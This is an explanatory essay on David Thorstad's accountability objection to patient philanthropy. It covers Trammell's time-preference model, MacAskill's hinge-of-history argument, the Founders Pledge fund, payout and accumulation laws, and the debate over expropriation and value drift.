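# David Thorstad's critique of patient philanthropy and of saving for a hinge of history

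## The case for investing charitable money and giving it later

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money now to give more, or give better, much later, possibly after decades or centuries. Most of the debate has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Much of the debate is a response to the work of Philip Trammell, an economist at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

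A donor with $1,000 can give it to a charity today, or invest it and leave trustees to give away the proceeds in a hundred years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the second option in "Billionaire philanthropy", a series on the blog Reflective Altruism. One of his objections concerns accountability, the duty of people with power to answer to those they affect, who can correct or remove them.

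### Compound growth and its limits

At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in 100 years. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*, round this to $125,000 and give $17 million for 200 years. In their interview, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published on 17 March 2020, Trammell used a higher rate, based on the US stock market's average return of over 7% a year for a century. At that rate, money doubles about once a decade and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred years. Any reason for giving now has to outweigh that growth. Earlier blog posts had mostly considered waits of about ten years, though Trammell said the economist Robin Hanson had considered centuries.

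Growth alone does not justify waiting, because the recipients could invest the money themselves. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people, who put it in an index fund earning 7% a year. After a century they have $8.68 trillion. If the donor instead invests the money in the same fund and hands it over after a century, the recipients get the same amount but can't use any of it in the meantime. Real recipients would probably buy food, medicine or a roof instead of shares, which Bouchard takes as a sign that these purchases do them more good than investing would.

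The price of doing good also rises as people get richer. In a second example, Bouchard supposes that by 2126 the poorest countries are as rich per person as the United States is today, and that saving a life there costs $7.5 million instead of the $3,000 to $5,500 it costs now. The donor would save at least 1,818,000 lives by spending the $10 billion at once, but only 1,157,000 by spending the $8.68 trillion a century later. Bouchard concedes that the result depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow. At any future price below about $4.8 million a life, waiting would save more lives.

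Waiting to give does more good if invested money grows faster than its usefulness shrinks. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares the two rates for cash gifts, assuming that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Global shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the last 125 years, while income at the 10th percentile worldwide has risen by 2.62% a year over the last 35. At those rates, a gift does about 2.6% more good for each year it is delayed. But these are past rates, and a donor planning for a century needs some reason to expect the gap to last.

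### Trammell's argument from time preference

Trammell attributes this to pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Economists express it as an annual rate, δ. Someone with a δ of 3% values wellbeing next year about 3% less than the same amount of wellbeing this year, even if it is certain to arrive.

Consider a person deciding whether to spend one more dollar this year or to save it. Saved at a return of r, the dollar comes back as 1 + r dollars. Each of those does the saver less good than a dollar does today, because the saver expects to be richer by then. If the saver's consumption grows at a rate g, the worth of an extra dollar falls by about ηg a year, where η (eta) measures how fast extra money loses value as a person gets richer. With η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the worth of an extra dollar; with η = 2 it cuts it to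 a quarter. The saver then takes off a further δ for the delay itself. While r is larger than the two deductions together, saving more is worthwhile, and while it is smaller, spending more is. People therefore adjust their saving until

r = δ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey equation, named after Frank Ramsey for his 1928 work. Kelleher and Wagner define δ, η and g in the same way when they apply it to climate damage.

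A donor with no pure time preference faces the same return and recipients who grow richer at the same rate, but has no reason to subtract δ. Each year of delay increases the size of the gift by r and reduces the value of each dollar by ηg. The net gain is r − ηg per year, which by the Ramsey equation equals δ, the rate at which other people discount the future.

If r = 5%, g = 2% and η = 1, the gain is 3% a year, or about twentyfold over a century with continuous compounding. With yearly compounding it is closer to eighteenfold, because the fund grows to 131 times its original size while the recipients become seven times as rich and value each dollar a seventh as much.

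The size of the gain depends heavily on the inputs. In a reply beneath *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, the post's author notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses an η of 1.59. That value lowers the yearly gain to 1.8% and the gain over a century to about sixfold, and at η = 2.5 there is no gain. Faster growth in recipients' consumption also reduces the gain, which disappears at 5% growth a year when η = 1. Part of the return on shares compensates investors for risk, which the simple equation leaves out, so 3% is probably a high estimate of δ.

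Land prices offer a rough check. Trammell observed in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as the freehold, so a buyer can get the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the freehold price. This implies buyers discount future rents by about 2.3% a year, net of rent growth. Trammell used the example to show how patient people can leave the near term to others and "come to have more say" over the distant future. Lawyers use the term "dead-hand control" for this kind of power, in which past owners direct resources after their death.

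Trammell answered the first objection in a comment on Bouchard's post, *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*. The core assumption, Trammell wrote, is that the beneficiaries have some pure time preference or care imperfectly about later generations. If so, what they would choose for themselves is a poor guide to what is best for them and their descendants together. Bouchard responded by asking how much weight autonomy and the avoidance of paternalism should get. Trammell's position is easier to defend when the people who lose from early spending are not yet born, since nobody consulted them. It is harder to defend when the same person would rather have the money at 30 than at 60, because a donor who waits is overruling that person's choice about their own life.

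A real fund also faces a hazard rate, h, the chance per year that it stops serving its intended purpose. This may happen through expropriation (seizure, taxation, new law or litigation) or through value drift, in which later managers depart from the founder's aims. The yearly gain becomes δ − h. With δ at 3% and h at 1%, the gain over a century falls from twentyfold to about sevenfold. If h exceeds δ, the donor should not wait.

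The same quantities determine how fast a lone funder should spend. According to *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, the funder should spend a share (rη − r + δ)/η of the fund each year, a standard result it credits to Ramsey and, in this form, to Trammell. When η = 1, this share equals δ, so an impatient funder with a δ of 3% spends 3% a year. A patient funder discounts only for the hazard rate h, which replaces δ in the formula, and so spends 1% a year if the hazard rate is 1%.

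Few causes have only one funder, however, and Trammell's formal papers mostly study cases where a patient donor shares a cause with less patient ones. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) found that the patient donor often does best to invest everything until the fund is large enough to pay the other funders to delay their spending. The relative gain from doing so grows without limit as the patient donor's share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. He concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, whether they aim to improve lives in the near term or to affect the long run.

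Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, treats the problem as a game between patient and impatient funders. In its simplest versions, the patient funders spend nothing at first and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funder spends so much early on that one more dollar would achieve less then than after that funder's money has run down, so the patient funder waits. The impatient funder has what Trammell calls a "first-mover advantage", because it can spend freely knowing that someone else will cover the later years. Even a slight difference in patience produces this split. Trammell applies the result to payout requirements, which set the minimum share of its assets that a foundation must legally spend each year. These would force a patient funder to spend in the period when its money adds least.

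The advice to spend nothing at first applies only when someone else is already funding the work. If a cause has no other funders, a patient donor would start spending immediately but slowly, like the lone funder above.

### MacAskill on the hinge of history

Opportunities also change. If a donor today can do something that no later donor can, having a larger sum to give in 2126 may not make up for missing the chance. The Oxford moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and the phrase now refers to a period in which a given amount of resources can affect the long-run future far more than at other times.

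In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a forum post of 3 September 2019, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill challenged the view that the present is the most influential time there will ever be. He noticed that people who think the very long-run future matters most also tend to hold this view, and that many of those he knew would have put the chance that it is true above 30%. The two beliefs are separate, and MacAskill accepted the first but doubted the second.

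A fuller version, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), appeared as a working paper in September 2020 and as a chapter in a volume on Parfit's legacy in 2022. In it, MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that one can do by directly spending a unit of resources at that time, rather than investing it. The definition covers knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have altered the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, had little influence in MacAskill's sense despite living at a pivotal time. This matters to donors because, for example, someone with a 60% chance of choosing the right use for a unit of money should hand it to a successor with an 80% chance, even at a loss of up to a fifth of the value at stake.

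MacAskill's first argument is about base rates. If nothing else distinguishes us, we should treat our place among all the people who will ever live as a random draw. Suppose that a hundred trillion people are still to come, a small number by the standards of the literature. The chance that we are among the million most influential is then one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten would require evidence that favours the hypothesis that we are among them by a factor of about ten million. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance favours its hypothesis by a factor of about three. The case for a hinge rests on informal arguments about extinction risk, or about a technology that would let one generation fix its values permanently, with AI more capable than people as the leading candidate. MacAskill thinks it more likely that this reasoning contains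 a mistake than that it correctly identifies the most important people in history.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, proposed starting from a Jeffreys prior instead. MacAskill agrees that earlier people may well have more influence, but he thinks the reasons for this should be treated as evidence. He also objects that Ord's figure depends heavily on which group is counted. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in the definition of influence.

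The base-rate argument has a further weakness as advice to donors, because no one can send money to most of those hundred trillion people. A donor has to compare the present only with times that a fund could plausibly reach, and MacAskill accordingly restates the claim for the next thousand years. If we compare ten centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential starts at one in ten. Extraordinary evidence is then no longer necessary, since evidence that favours our century by a factor of ten raises that chance to slightly better than even.

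The case therefore depends more on the second argument, which is inductive. Influence has risen, mainly because knowledge has grown, and knowledge should keep growing. MacAskill asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have tried to improve the long-run future or passed the money on to us. That person believed that witches could summon storms, regarded slavery as natural, and knew nothing of most threats to human survival. The answer is less obvious for 1970, but the idea of nuclear winter dates only from the 1980s, and in 1970 people could have done little about engineered pathogens or AI. Trammell made the same point when he told Wiblin and colleagues that a donor two centuries ago could not have known that distributing bed nets against malaria was a good idea.

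MacAskill treats rapid growth as the best evidence against his view. The world economy cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years it would have to be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. We therefore live in an exceptional period, in which people may well discover the few inventions that determine the rest of history. MacAskill takes this as a reason to think that the most influential people live within the next few thousand years, which still leaves many later centuries to save for. That reply is weaker if the decisive invention is close. The obvious candidate is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and the evidence about its timing has changed a lot since 2020.

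The argument for saving uses Trammell's model. As MacAskill describes it, the good a donor does at a given time depends on the amount spent, how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and how influential the time is. Investing increases the amount a donor can spend. At a 5% return, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, and if returns exceed world growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy becomes seven times as large. Giving now does more good only if influence falls enough to outweigh this growth. Over a century at 5%, before any allowance for risk or diminishing returns, the present would have to be more than 131 times as influential as 2126. If influence is rising, as the inductive argument suggests, then investment growth and influence both favour saving. MacAskill does not expect the wait to go on for ever, because the growth of knowledge will level off and each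 generation that waits has less future left to affect.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

A patient donor needs a way to recognise the right moment to spend. In March 2020 Trammell thought the new coronavirus was unlikely to be that moment. He expected most of the damage to fall within a few years, so governments and impatient donors would gladly pay for the response. Patient donors should therefore wait, he thought, for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects.

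Founders Pledge, a charity that asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their proceeds to good causes, opened a fund for this purpose in 2021. The fund took nearly two years to prepare and started with $1 million from its first supporters. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes it as a special trust within the charity's UK entity that invests to make grants that safeguard and improve the long-term future. A management committee that includes Trammell decides when to spend.

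According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page, the money is first invested in a low-fee global index fund, and Founders Pledge covers the running costs. Until an extraordinary need or opportunity arises, the committee gives away less than 1% of the fund each year, to stay practised at making grants. It gave $2,000 in September 2023, $2,600 in August 2024 and, in September 2025, $5,393 to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. The 2025 grant was under 0.2% of the $3.25 million the page shows as invested. In *Founders Pledge: Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, calls it an "emergency fund" for the long-term future. Giving What We Can has since removed the fund from its recommendations, because it now lists only programmes backed by evaluators that its researchers have examined and chosen to rely on.

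Once the fund reaches $10 million, it can invest more widely, since private equity becomes practical at about that size. It becomes an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it then holds at least $10 million. Founders Pledge chose $100 million because it judged that a fund of that size could cover its own costs and would be too great a responsibility for the parent charity's board. Growing at 5% a year from $3.25 million, the fund would take about 70 years to reach $100 million. It would have to triple to qualify under the ten-year rule in 2031, and it needs new donors to do that.

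## Thorstad's objection from accountability and the law

The committee that runs the Patient Philanthropy Fund manages only $3.25 million, so it has little power over anyone. But the argument for saving applies to any sum, and a billionaire who followed it could leave a fund that grows for centuries. David Thorstad's objection is about who could hold the managers of such a fund to account.

### The "Billionaire philanthropy" series

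Thorstad started the blog in December 2022 while a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, which is also Trammell's institute. In *New blog*, Thorstad (2022) presented it as criticism from someone who shares many of effective altruism's views and methods but wants to change some of its practices. One of its first four series is about the role billionaire philanthropists play, and should play, in the movement and in a democratic society. Thorstad has since become an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University (Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*).

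In April 2023 Thorstad discussed the series on a podcast. According to the host's announcement, *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk*, they talked about the outsized influence billionaires can gain through philanthropy and how democratic societies and effective altruists should respond. The seventh part of the series appeared on 14 November 2024, and Jacobine (2024) shared its introduction in *Billionaire philanthropy*. In that introduction, Thorstad compares today's donors with those of Christian Rome and America's Gilded Age. He suggests that philanthropists tend to favour the views and practices that made them successful, and find it hard to criticise the system that made them rich.

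In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that Thorstad was speculating about effective altruists' motives instead of arguing for a better use of the money. A commenter called Jason replied that critics may fairly point to a conflict of interest without proving that it changed a decision. The accountability objection applies even to unbiased donors, so it doesn't depend on who is right. In Prindle Institute's *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings likewise sets aside whether particular donors are good people and asks how a democracy should distribute control over public life.

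### The argument step by step

*Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, a forum post, reports Thorstad's view at second hand. In the 19th century, Thorstad points out, some governments restricted the creation of foundations because these gave a few people great influence without democratic accountability. Thorstad also warns that foundations with no expiry date can quietly accumulate power for decades. Applied to a fund that saves for generations, the argument goes like this:

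1. Whoever runs a large charitable fund has power over other people, because its grants help decide which problems get attention.
2. The people affected cannot question or remove the managers.
3. A fund that reinvests its returns and has no closing date gains power for generations.
4. People who hold lasting power over others should be accountable to them.
5. So donors should not build such funds, and the law should not let them, unless the people affected can correct or remove the managers.

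Americans had much the same argument over the Rockefeller Foundation. John D. Rockefeller's advisers began seeking a charter from Congress in 1910. To win over critics, they offered to cap the foundation's assets at $100 million, limit its lifespan, and let a group that included the US president and the chief justice veto new trustees. Congress still did not grant the charter, but New York State granted one in 1913 without those limits.

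Defenders of billionaire philanthropy reply that it is too small to threaten democracy, an argument the forum post credits to the blogger Scott Alexander. In the post's example, the 50 largest US donors gave $16 billion in 2024, while the federal budget was almost $7 trillion, over 400 times as much. But this compares one year's gifts with one year's spending, and a patient fund grows relative to the budget every year that its return exceeds the budget's growth. A fund of $10 billion equals about a seventh of 1% of the 2024 budget. If it earned 7% a year after inflation for a century while the budget grew by 2% a year, it would equal about a sixth of a year's federal spending. At a 5% return, it would equal only 2.6%. The objection is therefore strong against very large funds with high returns, but weak against someone who saves $1,000.

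An invested fund can have power before it spends. The patient donor in Trammell's model ends up rich enough to affect when other funders spend, and Trammell presents saving as a way to gain more say over the distant future.

The claim that nobody can remove the managers needs qualifying, because the Charity Commission in England and Wales and attorneys general in the American states can act against trustees who misuse a charity's money. These authorities check whether trustees obey the law and pursue the charity's stated purposes, but the people affected by its grants have no vote on what those purposes should be.

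One commenter on the forum post complained that nobody objects when billionaires buy yachts, and said the real objection must be to having billionaires at all. The commenter is partly right, since a billionaire's private fortune is no more accountable than a foundation. But buying a yacht uses up the money, while a patient fund keeps it growing. Donors also receive tax deductions, which the post describes as public subsidies for their favourite causes. If the fund waits a century to spend the money, taxpayers bear the cost of the deductions now and the benefits go to people not yet born.

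### Dead-hand control and the case for long views

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not tie up its successors' share. He calculated that debts and laws should lapse after about 19 years. A patient fund is easier to defend than an inherited debt because it leaves later people with more capital. But a founder who fixes the fund's purposes still exercises dead-hand control over how they use that capital.

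Critics disagree about how serious this is. Lechterman, a political theorist, notes that some people see elite philanthropy as an ordinary exercise of economic liberty, while others say it depends on and reinforces objectionable disparities in wealth. Those who take the first view will see little wrong with a rich person arranging for their money to be given away in 2126, though the freedom to spend one's own money doesn't obviously include a right to direct it long after death.

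Founders can reduce dead-hand control by writing a broad mission. *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* praises institutions such as the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation for moving from their Gilded Age origins towards more progressive grantmaking, and admits that many conservatives dislike perpetual foundations for this reason. A broad mission shifts power from the dead founder to living trustees, but the public cannot remove them either. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* mentions a related option, in which donors irrevocably give their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. This would stop donors from taking back control, but it would make the foundations accountable to the public only if their constitutions let outsiders appoint or dismiss trustees.

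In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich agrees that foundations fit awkwardly into a democracy because they answer to neither customers nor voters. But he defends them with a "discovery" argument, which holds that foundations are useful partly because they are free from ordinary accountability. Companies need profits fairly soon and politicians need results before the next election, but a foundation can pay for a social experiment that takes decades to show whether it works. If the experiment succeeds, governments can adopt the policy, and voters can then accept or reject it.

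A patient fund can take long views, but experiments cost money, and a fund that gives away less than 1% a year pays for very few. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* accepts that a perpetual foundation may suit a donor who is completely neutral between present and future people, but holds that, for those who value risk-taking, the discovery argument can favour foundations that spend all their money and close. Its example is the Gates Foundation, which began as a perpetual institution and then planned to close within 20 years of the deaths of its three trustees. In 2025 Bill Gates fixed the closing date at the end of 2045.

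MacAskill's case for waiting also depends on other people making discoveries, because it assumes that knowledge will keep growing while the fund saves. Bouchard calls this free-riding, since patient donors let others pay for progress and then claim better results. Jason, in a comment on *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, preferred to call it leverage. Jason suggested that someone who wanted to promote gay rights in 1900 might have done better to wait for a cultural change that money could not buy. That seems a fair defence of an individual donor who waits, but it does not make Reich's argument apply to the fund, which adds nothing to discovery while it waits.

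### Is patient philanthropy illegal?

According to Bouchard, Thorstad says that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. Bouchard finds such laws reasonable because they limit "the otherwise unlimited accumulation of wealth and power by foundations". Bouchard does not list the countries, and the laws support a weaker claim than the one attributed to Thorstad.

The United States comes closest to a ban. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 introduced a payout requirement for private foundations, which a single rich donor or family usually funds. Congress later simplified the requirement to 5% of investment assets a year, and reasonable administrative costs count towards the total. A foundation that pays out too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% of any shortfall it still does not pay out.

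At a 7% return, $1 grows about 868-fold over a century if the fund pays out nothing. If the fund instead pays out 5% of its assets at the end of each year, each dollar grows to $1.07 during the year and falls to about $1.0165 after the payout. After 100 years, the fund has grown about fivefold and given away roughly $13 for each dollar it started with. An economy growing at 2% a year would have grown sevenfold, so the fund's share of it would have fallen.

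At lower returns the fund barely grows. It needs to earn about 5.3% a year to keep its value after a 5% payout, slightly more than the long-run return on global shares. Many foundations also spend more than the law requires. Mintz and Hagle, in an article for the MacArthur Foundation, say that the foundation and some others have recently raised their payouts in response to federal spending cuts and threats to democracy.

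| What the fund does each year | Value of $1 after 100 years at 7% | Value of $1 after 100 years at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out nothing | $868 | $131 |
| Pays out 5% of its assets | $5.14 | $0.78 |

American donors have ways around the rule. With a donor-advised fund, a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. Federal law sets no minimum payout or deadline for these accounts, and a private foundation can generally meet its own 5% requirement by paying into one. Jason points out that donor-advised funds can also help a charity that depends on one rich donor avoid being classed as a private foundation, as it normally would be, because money it receives through such a fund counts as public support.

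The common law restricts gifts to charities less than gifts to families. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift must take effect within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the donor made it. A charitable trust, once established, can last for ever, and the rule does not stop property passing from one charity to another much later.

Courts can still refuse to enforce extreme plans. Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts to accumulate most of their income for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay for the government of Pennsylvania. The state's supreme court struck down the accumulation in 1979 as unreasonable, and the income went to a Unitarian church body instead.

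English law has no general payout requirement, but it limits accumulation. The banker Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to grow until every son, grandson and great-grandson then living had died. Parliament responded by restricting accumulation in 1800. The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 lifted the restrictions for most new private trusts, but it generally lets a new charitable trust accumulate income for only 21 years or, if the founder chooses, for the founder's lifetime. This limit seems to apply to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which is a special trust.

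The English limit applies to income such as dividends, but not to rises in share prices, so it slows a patient fund much less than the American rule does. If shares return 7% a year, of which two percentage points are dividends, a trust that reinvested everything for 21 years and then spent only its dividends would grow about 195-fold in a century.

According to All About Estates' *The Foundation Perpetuity Myth*, Canada's minimum payout is 5% a year, and many well-known private foundations there are slowly shrinking because they spend more than that. Australia also requires its private ancillary funds, the usual vehicle for family giving, to distribute 5%. German charities generally have to spend their income within about two years but may keep up to a third of their net investment income as reserves.

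Several Western democracies stop a tax-exempt foundation from saving nearly everything for a century, but calling patient philanthropy "illegal" is too strong. The laws mostly set conditions on tax-favoured institutions, and someone who keeps shares for life and leaves them to charity breaks none of them. Payout rules also address only part of Thorstad's worry, because they slow the growth of a fund's power without giving anyone outside the fund a say in how it spends the required 5%.

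Some critics doubt that even the 5% does enough. Rojc (2021), in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy"*, found it jarring that a new project proposed to spend essentially nothing during a crisis, and asked whether patience wasn't already the norm among foundations.

### What donors may do under existing rules

In a comment of 13 December 2025, Jason distinguishes what society should allow from what a donor should do under the existing rules. Jason would limit patient philanthropy roughly as US law limits private foundations, and would close some of the gaps in that law. But if society leaves the gaps open, Jason sees no inconsistency in using them, because refusing to save would put the donor's preferred causes at a disadvantage while other institutions, such as the Mormon church, kept building reserves.

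This argument works well against the legal half of the conclusion. Someone can vote for higher taxes and still claim every deduction, and a donor can support a payout requirement while saving as much as the law allows. The argument works less well against the moral half. If people who hold power owe accountability to those they affect, they owe it even when others hold power without accountability. A donor who accepts Jason's reasoning could still give outsiders some control over the fund.

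Jason's preferred rules would also end most patient philanthropy as Trammell describes it, since foundations would grow fivefold in a century when they might otherwise have grown 868-fold. Bouchard suggests that donors could invest their own money until a good opportunity arrives. Jason replies that this loses the benefit of committing the money irrevocably to charity. Donors would also be free to spend the money on anything, with even less oversight than a charity's trustees face.

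### What the recipients would choose

Bouchard's argument that poor people would rather have the money now raises the question of control for individual recipients. Bouchard tests the argument by asking whether the world's poorest people would want a foundation to take half their wealth or income and invest it for them for 20 years. Presumably they would not. Taking someone's money is worse than delaying a gift, so the comparison does not show that donors wrong anyone by waiting. But in both cases an outsider decides when poor people may use money meant for their benefit.

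The commenter groundsloth answered that many of the intended recipients do not exist yet. A donor who wants to help the people most in need in 100 years cannot ask them, and money given to their grandparents would partly go on the grandparents' own needs. Another commenter, David T, replied that those grandparents matter too and can often invest well. He said that in trials of cash transfers, a long-lasting tin roof returned at least 19% a year, far more than shares do.

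Replying on 29 December, Trammell accepted that living recipients may want the money sooner, but wrote that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, "which is to be more patient than they ...". This is a serious answer to Bouchard, because getting what they want now does not always make people better off.

But it strengthens the accountability objection. In Trammell's model, the gain from waiting comes from the donor being more patient than everyone else. That gain therefore depends on the people the fund is meant to help being unable to overrule it. If living recipients could remove the trustees, they would probably choose new ones who spent sooner, and much of the gain would disappear.

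The best defence of a patient fund is that unborn people also have a stake and no vote. Elected governments don't answer to them either, and the fund might correct for that. But that defence only gives trustees a reason to consider future people. It doesn't give those people, or anyone acting for them, a way to remove trustees who do it badly.

Norway shows that a public can itself choose to save for later generations. Its sovereign wealth fund invests the state's oil revenue under rules set by parliament, and the government aims to draw only about 3% of the fund a year. Norwegian voters can change that policy at any election. They are also far richer than the people Bouchard has in mind, who have more urgent uses for money.

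Bouchard would rather move the money to institutions in the recipients' countries, with people from those countries holding majority control. Those people could still decide to save some of it. Thorstad's objection would be much weaker against such a fund, but its founder would have to accept that it might spend everything within a few years.

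## Expropriation and value drift

Even donors who see nothing wrong with endless saving have reason to care about laws against it, because a fund cannot do any good in 2126 if a government has taken it by then. Thorstad's worry that foundations quietly accumulate power also suggests why a government might take the money. A large pool of idle money is tempting to tax, and few voters would miss it.

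Value drift is a different danger from expropriation, and *Should patient philanthropists invest differently* lists the two separately. A seized fund may still do some good, for example if the government spends it on hospitals, but a fund whose values have drifted keeps growing and may end up working against what its founder cared about.

### Adding the risks to the model

A fund that survives for 100 years does e^(100δ) times as much good as the donor could have done immediately. With an annual hazard rate of h, its chance of surviving that long is e^(−100h), so the expected good from waiting is e^(100(δ − h)) times the good from giving immediately. The table below assumes a δ of 3%.

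| Hazard rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | Expected good, relative to giving now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 37% | 7.4 |
| 3% | 5% | 1 |
| 4.6% | 1% | 0.2 |

The last row corresponds to a 99% chance of loss per century, an estimate that the essayist Gwern Branwen has used to argue against very long-lived funds.

These are averages, and even at an h of 1% the fund fails more often than not. Trammell accepts this. He has said that a patient donor who wants to raise human consumption in general might have to wait about a thousand years and would probably never reach that point, though waiting would still maximise expected welfare.

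The table counts a lost fund as worth nothing, which overstates the expected value if the new managers do harm. Suppose h is 1%, all of it from value drift, and the fund keeps growing whoever runs it. If a drifted fund's grants do half as much harm as the founder's would have done good, the expected value falls from 7.4 to about 1, and waiting gains almost nothing. If the drifted fund's grants instead do half as much good as the founder's would have, the expected value rises to nearly 14.

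Nobody knows h to within a percentage point, and in this model the uncertainty favours waiting. If h is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the expected value is about 3.8, compared with 1 if h were known to be 3%, because the lower rate raises the value far more than the higher rate reduces it. The economist Martin Weitzman argued more generally that when discount rates are uncertain, the lowest plausible rate matters most over long periods. When a commenter raised this point against him, Gwern replied that it was purely theoretical and didn't answer his historical evidence.

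### Risks that every saver faces

In a December 2025 comment on *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Trammell wrote that his argument is "entirely compatible" with a significant annual risk of expropriation. He did not explain why, but the Ramsey equation suggests a reason.

Suppose everyone who owns shares has a 1% chance each year of losing them to confiscation. People will save less until the return rises to compensate them. If δ is 3% and ηg is 2%, shares must return 6% in years when they are not confiscated. A patient donor earns the same 6%, then subtracts 2% because recipients are getting richer and 1% for the risk, which leaves 3%, the same as without the risk. So h should include only risks peculiar to the fund, such as a new law on foundations or a change in its trustees' values.

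*Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* tries to apply this idea. Financial markets show how much ordinary investors discount the future, so the philanthropic rate could be worked out from how far philanthropists differ from those investors. The post concludes that this difference is too hard to measure. It adds that, under some conditions, a philanthropist who discounts less than other people should give later, whatever the exact figures.

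Economists cannot observe δ directly, so they usually infer it by subtracting ηg from the return on investments. If that leaves 3%, but one percentage point of that compensates investors for the risk of confiscation, then pure time preference is only 2%. The gain over a century is then about sevenfold rather than twentyfold, even for a fund with no special risks. If the fund also faces an h of 1%, the gain is less than threefold.

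Past returns can also overstate what a fund will earn. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* points out that expropriation and value drift lower a fund's expected return by an amount that market averages do not show. Spreading the money over several funds makes a total loss less likely but does not reduce the average loss. Gwern adds that the usual averages come from countries whose markets survived, and suggests that the true return for the 20th century may have been nearer 2%. At that rate, with recipients' consumption growing at 2% and η at 1, waiting would gain nothing. The 5.2% average for global shares partly answers this objection, because its compilers count the Russian and Chinese markets as total losses after their revolutions.

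### Gwern and Trammell on old endowments

Gwern took the 99% figure from an estimate of how often businesses and other organisations die, and looked to history for confirmation. He wrote that there must have been scores of thousands of waqfs, which are permanent charitable or religious endowments under Islamic law, and that very few survive or saw their wealth grow. He knew of no survivors among the many endowed temples and hospitals of the Greek and Roman world.

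Trammell replied in his 2020 paper that many of the founders may not have intended their charities to last forever. Gwern answers convincingly that Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf, and that Christian donors paid for masses to continue until the Second Coming.

Trammell's statistical reply is stronger. Suppose a region has an independent 0.5% chance each year of a conquest that destroys all its waqfs. A waqf there then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If its founder split a billion-dollar endowment into a billion one-dollar endowments, a single conquest would destroy them all. Someone who counted them separately would conclude that fewer than one in a billion survive, although the risk had not changed.

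Gwern objected that real waqfs had separate managers, staff and tasks, and that shared causes of failure affect only our confidence in the failure rate, not the rate itself. That is correct, but the loss of confidence is large, because a thousand endowments seized by the same government provide little more evidence than a handful would.

A fund also doesn't need to last anywhere near a millennium for waiting to be worthwhile. With δ at 3%, waiting increases expected value if h is below 3%, which corresponds to an average life of more than 33 years. At Trammell's 0.5%, a fund lasts 200 years on average and almost certainly disappears within 2,000. So the disappearance of every Roman endowment is consistent with a hazard rate of 0.5%, at which a century of waiting multiplies expected value by 12. The 4.6% rate implies an average life of only 22 years, which is plausible for a small firm but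 seems short for an endowment, which doesn't depend on customers.

The waqfs may also have had problems specific to them. Schoenblum's *The Role of Legal Doctrine in the Decline of the Islamic Waqf* compares the waqf with the trust, the form that English and American donors use. If legal doctrine did much of the damage, the fate of the waqfs is weaker evidence about how a modern trust would fare.

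Few people have deliberately set up funds to grow for centuries, and Trammell thinks there are too few cases to draw conclusions from. Holdeen's trusts failed in court. But Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young craftsmen for 200 years, and by 1990 the two funds held several million dollars between them.

Gwern adds to the list the estate of Wellington Burt, an American lumber baron whose will delayed most of his heirs' inheritance for almost a century. Nobody seized the estate, and its trustees paid out little, but Gwern estimates that it fell from about $400 million to $100 million after inflation. Although it was a family fortune, not a charity, the case shows that a fund can also fail through poor investment.

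### Does the danger grow with the fund?

According to Gwern, Trammell's third reply was that long-lived funds are a bad idea only if the risk grows with their size. That claim is too strong, since a constant h above δ would also make them a bad idea. But size still matters a great deal to the argument, because a patient fund is supposed to become very large.

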